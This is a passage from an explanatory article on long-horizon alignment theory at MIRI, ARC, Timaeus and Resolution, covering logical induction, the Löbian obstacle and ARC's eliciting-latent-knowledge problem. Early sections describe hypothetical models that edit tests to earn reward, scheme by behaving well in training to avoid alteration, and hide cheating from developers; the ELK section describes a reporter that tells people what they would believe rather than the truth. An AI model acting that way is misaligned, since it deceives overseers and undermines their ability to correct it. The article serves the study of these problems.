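# Long-horizon alignment theory outside the frontier AI labs

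## What the programmes are and who runs them

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not test. Researchers mostly study it by changing something in an existing model's training, then measuring whether the model behaves better. A smaller group works on the mathematics, trying to prove theorems about reasoning and learning or to compute what a neural network will do from its internal numbers. They accept that years may pass before anyone uses the results.

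That second kind of work is long-horizon theory. Its payoff horizon is the time between doing the research and its first effect on how people build or judge AI systems. A better set of training examples might have a payoff horizon of weeks. A theorem about when a machine can trust a modified copy of itself might take ten years to have an effect, or might never have one.

Nonprofits and universities have done much of this theory. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have concentrated on their current models. Three programmes stand out. Agent foundations, which grew up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the mathematical study of what it means for a system with limited computing resources, itself part of the world, to reason, decide and trust its successors. The Alignment Research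 Center (ARC) looks for ways to find out what a neural network represents internally and to predict its behaviour from its inner workings. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, to study how networks develop during training. Since June 2026, a newer nonprofit, Resolution, has brought together people from agent foundations and Timaeus.

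### The failure all of them fear

A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. To train one, a developer runs it on many tasks, scores the outputs, and repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction improves the score. Write $D$ for the range of situations the network meets in training and $\ell(x, f(x))$ for the penalty that network $f$ receives for its output in situation $x$. Training lowers the average penalty, or loss:

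$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\ell(x,f(x))]$$

If a second network $g$ gives the same outputs as $f$ everywhere in $D$, then $L(f)=L(g)$, even if they behave differently outside $D$. A network's behaviour outside $D$ is its generalisation. For alignment, the most important case is generalisation from training to deployment, when people start using the system for real work.

A model that writes software might be rewarded when its program passes a set of tests. It could earn that reward by writing a correct program or by editing the tests. If the developer notices the edits and adds a penalty, and the editing stops, at least two kinds of model fit that result equally well: one that no longer tampers with tests anywhere, and one that no longer tampers where a penalty is likely to follow. More penalties of the same sort remove models that cheat clumsily, but they don't remove either of these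 two.

Researchers use "reward-seeking" for the second kind of model, which does whatever will score well, even when the developer would object if they knew. (Saying that a model "wants" or "seeks" something is shorthand for a prediction about how its behaviour will change with circumstances, not a claim about feelings.) A related and more worrying possibility is scheming, in which a model pursues a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it will be deployed or so that developers won't alter it. A scheming model may look better in tests than a reward-seeker because it has a standing reason to pass every one. If training happened to push a capable model towards such a goal, the resulting good scores would reinforce the change.

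Tougher testing is of limited help because a capable model may recognise a test. And once developers retrain every model they catch cheating, a model that is trying to avoid penalties has a reason to stop them from catching it. This hardly matters with a weak system, but it is one way people could lose control of a very capable system in wide use.

The same gap between training and use can arise without any hidden motive. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, points out in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in another setting. It lists triggers including a shift in the kind of input the model receives, a prompt from an adversary looking for the worst case, and a reward signal that measures the wrong thing.

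The argument shows that training scores cannot be used to distinguish the good model from the bad one, but not that training produces the bad one. Training reaches some networks far more readily than others with equally low loss, and if it tends to reach the well-behaved ones, ordinary methods may be good enough. Much of the disagreement between theorists and experimenters is about this possibility. Experimenters hope to find changes to training that make a well-behaved model more likely, and they test those changes on current models. Before anyone trains the next, more powerful model, theorists want a reason to expect the changes to work on it too.

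### What would count as a reason

Resolution's founders ask whether the alignment developers can observe in situations they control, such as training and evaluations, carries over to situations they cannot easily control, such as long tasks carried out at large scale in the world. The founders distinguish two kinds of reasons to be confident that it does.

One is a better science of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. If researchers knew in enough detail how the training data and the optimisation process shape the finished network, they could rule out certain outcomes in advance. The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure converges to an acceptably low chance of unsafe behaviour once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Resolution would like such a proof for debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against one another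 before a judge, among other procedures. The literature contains guarantees of this form for some simpler learning algorithms but none for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to supply one. It plans to prove theorems under explicit assumptions about training, then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can. Even if this succeeded completely, somebody would still have to argue separately that the remaining differences between the theorem's assumptions and actual training are harmless.

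ARC wants to understand a particular trained network from its weights, well enough to predict what it would do in cases nobody has run. Researchers often call this white-box analysis, as opposed to judging a model by its outputs alone.

Agent foundations starts at an earlier stage, when the right definitions are still missing. MIRI (2013) divided its open questions into "math problems", which could be stated crisply, and "philosophy problems", which could not yet be. Its example of a philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values. Its example of a math problem was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty about self-modifying systems that comes from mathematical logic. MIRI hoped that all the philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, and cited Shannon's theory of information and Kolmogorov's work on complexity as cases where an obscure idea had already been made mathematical.

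Theory in this sense can include experiments. Timaeus described its approach from the beginning as running from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments, and Resolution plans to do both. Unlike most lab work, these experiments are meant to test a general account that should also hold for models that do not exist yet.

### How the organisations came about

- April 2013: MIRI, which had recently dropped the name Singularity Institute, cut back its public outreach and made mathematical research its priority. It reasoned that a mathematician could take up a crisply stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI.

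- April 2021: Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI at the end of January, announced ARC under his forum name, paulfchristiano (2021), in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*. He was its only researcher at the time, and he was working on theory.

- October 2023: van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Announcing Timaeus*, introduced an organisation for singular learning theory and its application to alignment. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, directed the research.

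- June 2024: MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, because the two senior figures who had sponsored it, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubted that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI (2024) said the researchers, Scott Garrabrant among them, would carry on independently.

- June 2026: Researchers from Timaeus and from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a joint nonprofit called Sequent, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported on 15 June. Two weeks after the launch the founders renamed it Resolution, having discovered, as Irving, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, explained, that a friend's month-old startup already had the first name.

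- Summer 2026: Christiano, who had spent the intervening period on AI safety work for the US government, returned to ARC as executive director, though he gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

Resolution started an agent foundations team in the same months. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and says they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. Resolution also obtained far more money than this kind of research has usually had. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the award comes from a single philanthropic funder, and about a third of it is conditional on hiring and computing needs.

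ARC's evaluation project, ARC Evals, became the separate organisation METR, as METR's *Paul Christiano* confirms. METR tests what AI models can do, and ARC kept the theoretical work.

### How far outside the labs

The programmes have close ties to the companies. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its outputs and became a standard way of training chatbots. Geoffrey Irving, who heads research at Resolution, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before he became chief scientist of UK AISI. OpenAI has also funded outside research, contributing £5.6m of the £27m that UK AISI reports for the Alignment Project, a grant scheme whose first 60 awards include work in mathematics and learning theory.

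The most recent and closest tie dates from September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the foundation's own notice he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano, who heads one of the main independent theory groups, now helps to oversee safety at a frontier lab. "Outside the labs" therefore refers to who employs the researchers and sets their agenda, and does not imply that they have little contact with the labs.

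The table lists each programme and the first practical use its researchers hope for. The last row covers Resolution's whole portfolio, which includes agent foundations, singular learning theory, and work on debate and other forms of oversight.

| Programme | Host | Central question | First practical use hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | MIRI until June 2024; now a team at Resolution | How will a very capable system behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents? | Design decisions that rest on precise reasoning about situations nobody has seen; no near-term product |
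| Eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments | ARC | Can an explanation built from a network's weights predict what it will do where nobody has tested it? | Warning that a model's good behaviour will fail in new conditions, then a training loss that penalises such models |
| Singular learning theory | Timaeus; since June 2026 also Resolution | How does structure form inside a network as it trains? | Evaluations that rest on an understanding of the network, to catch dangerous capabilities or values as they form |
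| Resolution's wider portfolio | Resolution | Does alignment in controlled situations carry over to uncontrolled ones? | Changes to post-training, the stage that shapes a model's conduct after it has learned from bulk data |

This arrangement raises the question of whether the frontier labs' product cycles leave room for long-horizon theory. Resolution's founders think the pull toward near-term work is strong. They considered joining a lab but decided against it, partly because they expected urgent work on present systems to crowd out everything else.

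The other question is what justifies waiting for the theory when very powerful AI may arrive first. In 2021, Christiano saw a good chance of large improvements in alignment "within the next few years" and of the leading labs adopting them. Gillen writes that his team's work, and in his opinion most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) comes soon. He ranks efforts to delay or stop the race towards it above the research he has just joined.

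## Agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI's case for agent foundations starts from a comparison with chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and choosing a move that guarantees the best result. Nobody could run such a program, but engineers now knew what their practical programs were approximating. Alignment has no equivalent. Even with a computer of unlimited speed and memory, programmers could not write a system that reliably pursues a goal of their choosing in the real world. MIRI concluded that lack of computing power can't be the main problem, because nobody can yet say precisely what the program should do.

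MIRI's researchers called the remedy "deconfusion", which meant replacing vague ideas with ones clear enough to calculate with. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) still regards confusion about basic concepts, including human values, as the bottleneck in AI safety.

One can accept all this and still doubt that theory has to come first. Steam engines ran for a century before anyone had a decent theory of thermodynamics. MIRI answers that engineers could study a burst boiler and build a better one, but people who build a system much more capable than themselves might not get a second attempt. The case for doing the mathematics early therefore depends heavily on a prediction about how AI will fail. Someone who expects a long run of small, correctable failures has much less reason to want the theory in advance.

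### An agent that is part of its world

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's 2014 research agenda for MIRI divided the work into topics such as logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Demski and Scott Garrabrant organised much the same problems around one objection to the textbook model of an agent, that it treats the agent as separate from its environment.

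In the textbook picture, the agent sits outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. It receives observations through one fixed channel and acts through another. The player can, at least in principle, hold the whole game in mind, and nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. An AI system running on a computer in a building has none of these protections. It is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, and both those surroundings and its own actions can damage it, copy it or change its code.

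Several difficulties follow, the first of which is how to evaluate actions that an agent will not take. Suppose a deterministic program is comparing three actions. It will take exactly one, and a good enough reasoner could determine which from the code. To evaluate the other two, the program has to work out what would happen if its code returned an output that it does not return. In classical logic anything follows from a false premise, so logic alone gives no sensible answer.

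Another difficulty is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a complete model of it, let alone one that includes the agent's own model. Standard Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict well. Its usual guarantees assume that the list includes the true hypothesis, which is almost never the case for an embedded agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. Roughly, their theory allows a hypothesis to describe only part of how the world behaves, and the agent prepares for the worst that the rest could do.

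An embedded agent can also rewrite itself or build something more capable. It then has to decide whether the result will serve the same ends, even though it cannot predict what the result will do. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem robust delegation, and human developers of advanced AI face it too. A related worry is that an agent's internal parts might pursue ends that conflict with those of the whole, for example if a powerful search process inside the agent finds something that itself pursues a goal.

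Some of the later work drops the textbook assumption that the boundary between agent and environment is given. One example is Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which MIRI named in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), along with infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public research of the year. In a Cartesian frame, the boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation, so one can compare divisions and ask when one agent is part of another. Cartesian frames are a proposal for better definitions, and their value depends on what people can prove with them.

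### Logical induction

The programme's most substantial theorem concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about how a coin landed, but not about facts that one could deduce, such as the output of a known program that nobody has had time to run.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim $\phi$ that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, it follows from $1+1=2$, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so if $\phi$ is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of $1+1=2$, even without having computed any digits of $\pi$. An embedded agent that reasons about computer programs, including its own, needs rules that let it be uncertain about results it hasn't yet computed.

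*Logical Induction* models a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language has a share that pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day $n$, $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the probability the reasoner assigns to $\phi$ that day. A slow theorem-prover outputs a growing list of results, $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq\dots$. For instance, $D_n$ might contain everything that Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) can prove in at most $n$ characters.

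A trader is a strategy that looks at the prices up to day $n$ and places orders. It must produce each day's strategy in time polynomial in $n$, which is what "efficiently computable" means here. To value the trader's holdings on day $n$, the authors consider every assignment $\mathbb{W}$ of true and false to sentences that respects basic logic and agrees with $D_n$. Call these the plausible worlds, $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$. If $T_i$ stands for the trades of day $i$, the trader exploits the market when the set of values

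$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum and can nevertheless make unlimited profit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

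Suppose a market prices "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover publishes the result on day $t$, the trader can never lose more than $0.5t$ dollars. From then on, each share is certain to be worth \$1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit and the market fails the criterion.

A similar argument shows that a logical inductor's price for any single sentence must converge. If it did not, there would be some $p$ and $\varepsilon$ such that the price fell below $p-\varepsilon$ and rose above $p+\varepsilon$ infinitely often. A trader could then buy one share at each low, sell it at the next high and gain at least $2\varepsilon$ per cycle, while never holding more than one share.

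An ordinary program can compute the $n$-th digit of $\pi$ in time polynomial in $n$, so a permitted trader can find out by day $n$ whether that digit is even and bet on the answer. On day $n$, the price of the claim "the $n$-th digit of $\pi$ is even" must therefore be close to 1 if the claim is true and close to 0 if it is false, with an error that vanishes as $n$ grows.

To get a case that stays hard, Garrabrant and colleagues replace $n$ by $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, which grows so fast that no trader could reach the digit in question. By their theorem, if a fixed fraction $p$ of the claims in a sequence are true and no efficient trader can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction, the day-$n$ price of the $n$-th claim must approach $p$. In their example, the claim that such a digit is a 7, the price approaches 10 cents. For the claim that the digit is even, it approaches 50 cents. Both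 limits assume that the digits of $\pi$ are patternless in the sense the theorem requires, which nobody has proved. If they are, a market that kept charging 60 cents for evenness would lose money to a trader that sold at that price and paid out on about half the shares, provided the trader capped its outstanding bets to survive a bad run. Once the theorem-prover settles a particular digit, the price of the claim about it moves to \$0 or \$1.

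This is close to how a sensible person treats a digit they can't compute, and it follows from the ban on exploitation. "Logical Induction" derives many other properties from the same ban. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution. If exactly one of several claims must be true, the sum of their prices approaches 1, often long before anyone can prove which one is true.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem-prover. The construction lists all efficient traders, limits each one's losses with a budget, and combines them with shrinking weights into one trading firm. Each day the algorithm chooses prices at which the firm can make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, but these prices prevent that.

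Suitable prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly to prices. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, in which case everyone should buy, and false otherwise, in which case everyone should sell. Orders must therefore vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. As $n$ grows, the inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can determine which side they fall on.

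The algorithm is impractical because it finds patterns by brute force, and *Logical Induction* describes its running time as "abysmal". The paper also proves that no logical inductor can have a computable bound on how quickly it learns. Suppose a computable rule gave, for each provable sentence and each $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price must exceed $1-\varepsilon$. For any sentence, one could then run two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a missed deadline. The first would end if the sentence were provable, and the second would eventually end if it were not, because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below 1. Together the searches would decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do.

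No one can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It forms beliefs but makes no decisions. It also leaves open the problem of reasoning about untaken actions, because Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that it gives reasonable answers about what would follow from a false mathematical claim. They give a good definition of one part of reasoning and prove that something satisfies it, but their theorem does not justify confidence in the price a logical inductor assigns to a particular claim on a particular day.

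### The Löbian obstacle

The other result is about trust. It uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write $\Box\phi$ for the arithmetical statement that $T$ proves $\phi$. Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\phi\rightarrow\phi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\phi.$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\phi$, then $\phi$" only for sentences $\phi$ that it already proves, even though the statement looks like a modest claim about $T$'s own reliability. When $\phi$ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system like $T$ cannot prove its own consistency.

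The proof uses a standard self-reference technique to construct a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi\rightarrow\phi$. The sentence $\phi$ follows from $\psi$ and $\Box\psi$ together. This derivation can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\phi$. With the assumption $\Box\phi\rightarrow\phi$, $T$ then proves $\Box\psi\rightarrow\phi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. Since $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$, and $\phi$ follows.

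Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named the Löbian obstacle in 2013, asked what this means for a machine that acts on proofs. Suppose an agent A takes an action only if $T$ proves the action safe. A is deciding whether to build a more capable successor, B, which would follow the same rule with the same $T$.

1. A can read B's code, so $T$ proves that if B takes an action $b$, then $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)$.
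2. To approve B, A needs a proof that if B takes action $b$, then $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, for whatever $b$ B might choose.
3. The natural way to get from one to the other is the principle $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(b)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this principle only for those actions that it already proves safe. If it proved the principle for all actions, it would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.
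5. A could instead check in advance each action that B might take. But the point of building B is that it will find actions A has not thought of.

So A cannot approve B this way, even though B uses exactly the same standard as A. The same problem prevents A from approving a plan to leave itself switched on until tomorrow.

One workaround is to have the successor use a weaker formal system. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with the added axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true. An agent using $T_1$ can approve a successor using $T$. Repeating this construction ten times gives $T_{10}$, and an agent that starts with $T_{10}$ can license a chain of at most ten successors, each using a weaker system than the one before. Researchers at MIRI found constructions that avoid this loss of strength in restricted settings, but none that is a natural design for an agent.

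Logical induction offers another way out, because a logical inductor relies on probabilities where A relied on proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a self-trust theorem which says, roughly, that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big)\gtrsim p.$$

A logical inductor gives $\phi$ a probability of at least about 95% conditional on later giving it a probability above 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for $\phi$ is low. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, so the inductor's current and future probabilities can still differ on paradoxical sentences. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic also becomes confident that the system will produce no contradiction within any computable number of steps, but it stays uncertain whether the system is consistent over an unlimited number of steps.

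This is real progress on the half of the problem that concerns belief. The other half concerns action, and a logical inductor doesn't act. Its self-trust also holds only in the long run and applies only to later states of the same process, whereas A would be handing over to a different and more capable machine. "Logical Induction" says that the subject needs a separate paper.

Löb's theorem also interferes with choices between actions. Suppose a program must take either \$5 or \$10. It searches for proofs of what each choice would lead to, then acts on the first pair it finds. Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get nothing". If the program found a proof of $S$, it would take the 5. Both halves of $S$ would then be true, the second because the program doesn't take the 10. $T$ can formalize this reasoning, so it proves $\Box S\rightarrow S$, and by Löb's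 theorem it proves $S$. A program that finds this proof first will take the smaller sum, even though the proof is valid. Demski and Garrabrant use a version of the example to show why "what would happen if I did this" needs a better definition than logical implication.

Löb's theorem is useful in other settings, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two programs. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If each program can read the other's code and cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, both cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This is because if $T$ proved that both cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem $T$ does prove it. The argument assumes unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to searches with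 limited resources, in a paper that MIRI announced somewhat belatedly in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). The paper is a solid piece of later Löbian mathematics, though it bears more on cooperation than on when to trust a successor.

Demski made that question his main research programme, under the name "tiling agents". An agent "tiles" if, given the chance to modify itself, it preserves some chosen property, such as one that matters for safety, even if everything else about it changes. Demski wants to find conditions under which an AI system would keep its safety properties through self-modification, and conditions under which people could justifiably trust an AI system. He thinks both problems involve trusting something one can't predict in detail, relying instead on general facts about it, such as its goals.

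### The argument about machine learning

None of this mathematics involves neural networks, but the systems that worry people are networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. These networks don't act on proofs or set prices for sentences of arithmetic. Critics of agent foundations say that logical inductors may be a fine model of reasoning, but that an engineer with a misbehaving chatbot can do nothing with them. They conclude that the research has no bearing on the systems it is supposed to make safe, a doubt that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of MIRI, also raised in its reviews.

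Garrabrant and colleagues answered part of this in advance. They expected practical systems to use shortcuts and approximations, and thought engineers could more easily make those systems reliable if they could relate the shortcuts to an ideal algorithm with known good behaviour. As a precedent, they cite a predictor Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. No computer can run it, but its approach of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They also cite variational autoencoders, a kind of neural network whose design its inventors could relate to exact Bayesian inference.

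The precedents show that an impractical ideal can be useful, but in each case someone had to find a practical approximation. "Logical Induction" sketches an experiment that would use gradient descent to find roughly stable prices for a collection of fast traders in a limited domain. It leaves open whether the result would respect logical patterns in practice. Until someone finds a practical approximation, the analogy with the precedents is only a reason for hope.

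Another reply is that the problems don't depend on how a system works inside. Any system that can reason about its own code or help design the next system faces some version of the trust problem, whether it runs on proofs or on learned weights. This seems right about the problems, but the results depend on more specific assumptions. The Löbian obstacle is a theorem about an agent that acts only on what it can prove. A neural network that writes its successor's training code doesn't need a proof to act, so the obstacle won't stop it, and the danger is that it will go ahead without good grounds for trust. To make the theory useful here, someone would have to say what would count as good grounds for a trained network.

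Some people at MIRI worked closer to current methods. One of them, Evan Hubinger, spent much of 2020 comparing eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. But MIRI's largest effort took a more radical approach, looking for a way to build AI that did not rely on gradient descent.

### Two retreats

That effort began in 2017. MIRI said it was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and trying to build parts of cognition whose workings people could see. The work involved more engineering than agent foundations did, and MIRI kept most of it private.

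In December 2020 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He was unsure whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 research and others moved to new experiments.

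The statement was about the failure of MIRI's private project, though people often take it as a verdict on agent foundations. In the same document, MIRI praised Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism and listed several new results by Demski. Work on embedded agency and related topics continued for another three and a half years. Soares wrote in 2020 that the field was working to a deadline, so a project moving slowly enough was worth dropping for one with a better chance. MIRI's leaders eventually applied the same reasoning to agent foundations.

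By the beginning of 2024, MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research, their own or anyone else's, would succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. They had made policy and public communication their priorities, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team that June, after considering whether to give the team a new focus or keep it as a semi-independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure but raised its own restricted funds. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" when it announced the decision.

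One reader objected that a pause in AI development is only useful if somebody does the necessary research during it, so an organisation campaigning for a pause should want to support this team. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leadership as a whole didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. The staff member still thought it was good that the work existed. Lack of money doesn't appear to explain the decision, since MIRI expected that December to end the year with reserves of \$16 million, a little over two years' spending.

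The closure is stronger evidence about what Soares and Yudkowsky expected than about the mathematics. Both were well informed and had more reason than most to want the research to succeed. Nobody had found an error in logical induction or shown that the trust problem was insoluble, but Soares and Yudkowsky had changed their estimate of how much time remained. Whether that estimate should also count against other theoretical programmes is a separate question.

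Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision about the team's future, and after that on grant applications and looking for jobs. He had no funding yet and had opened a page where readers could support him directly. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, and he intended to.

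Demski also criticised the secrecy of MIRI's research. He accepted that some work should stay private, chiefly work that could make AI dangerously more capable, but he found it hard to see how secret research could do any good. MIRI had always assumed that "something would happen" if it came up with a sufficiently good idea, and he never learned what. He also thought secrecy slowed the work considerably by removing outside feedback, though some at MIRI disagreed. Outsiders had a similar complaint. In the comments on MIRI's (2025) fundraising appeal, a reader who believed MIRI had deliberately kept most of its work private asked for a list of several years' outputs and budgets. MIRI's record is hard to judge because outsiders can check the published theorems but can't tell how much effort went into the private research or whether any of it was valuable.

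MIRI has not made agent foundations a priority again. In its December 2024 update, it wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research. It dated the scaling back of its alignment programme to late 2020 and 2021, which may be partly why people conflate the two retreats.

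The research has continued elsewhere. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that it was still working on infra-Bayesianism, including an application to the interpretation of quantum physics, and was separating this work from its other activities. Garrabrant and Demski's move to Resolution may matter for the argument about machine learning, because they now work alongside people who study how neural networks learn. These colleagues are better placed than MIRI was to find out whether a condition for trust can be stated for a trained network.

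## ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge

ARC started from trained networks rather than the ideal reasoners that MIRI's mathematics described. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, how to get a model to report what it internally represents when people can't check the answer. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Here, a model "knows" a fact if, roughly, something in its computation tracks the fact and its outputs depend on it. They had no formal definition of knowledge, and worked with examples clear enough that nobody would argue about the word.

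### The diamond in the vault

ARC's running example is a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices that a computer can operate, in combinations too complicated for people to follow. A neural network, the predictor, receives the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. A search procedure tries many sequences on the predictor. People judge samples of forecast footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the sequence that the second model scores highest.

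People can therefore use plans they don't understand, as long as they can recognise a good result. But suppose that under one plan a thief steals the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast footage shows the diamond on its pedestal, so the plan gets the top score. A more powerful search makes this worse, because it selects for footage that looks right, and tampering is one way to produce it.

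The predictor's forecast is correct here, since the camera will show a diamond. To make that forecast, the network had to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. If people could ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an answer based on that part of the computation, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

Extra cameras would catch some thieves, but Christiano and his co-authors didn't want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

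### Two reporters with the same score

A developer adds a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. The reporter gets a good score when its answers match theirs. The developer hopes it will also answer truthfully in cases that people can't follow.

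Write $v$ for the footage so far, $a$ for the actions, $z$ for the predictor's internal state and $\hat v$ for the forecast footage. At least two reporters would do perfectly in training:

$$R_{\text{direct}}(q)=\mathrm{Ans}\big(q,\,T(z)\big)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{sim}}(q)=\mathrm{Ans}\big(q,\,H(v,a,\hat v)\big)$$

Here $T$ translates the predictor's internal variables into human concepts, and $H$ is the account of events a person would infer from the footage and the actions. $\mathrm{Ans}$ extracts the answer to question $q$ from either account. The first reporter is the direct translator and the second is the human simulator.

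Suppose the predictor has variables recording what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator uses those variables to find the diamond and checks which description fits. The human simulator ignores them and works out what a viewer would conclude.

In the easy cases a viewer's conclusions are correct, so $T(z)$ and $H(v,a,\hat v)$ give the same answers and the two reporters have the same loss. When the thief hides the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

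### Building and breaking

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a conceivable world where it might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is incoherent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new strategy.

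To win a round, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that its internal state reflects the right answer. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely. In most of ARC's examples, both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Nobody expects a real neural network to be so simple, but a strategy that fails even in these examples doesn't work in every case.

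The first proposals tried to find better training data. In one, a human operator runs the vault, tampers with the camera on purpose and labels the result. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and a viewer doesn't think of that flaw, a reporter that imitates the viewer will get the answer wrong. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws, passes training, and later fails on an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

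AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than it would take to explain it in a way people can follow. ARC wanted a solution that required only slightly more computation than training the original system. Within that limit, people might be unable to learn some of what the predictor knows. Christiano and his co-authors decided that better data would not be enough, and began to look for penalties on how a reporter works internally.

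One such penalty is on complexity. Training would then minimise

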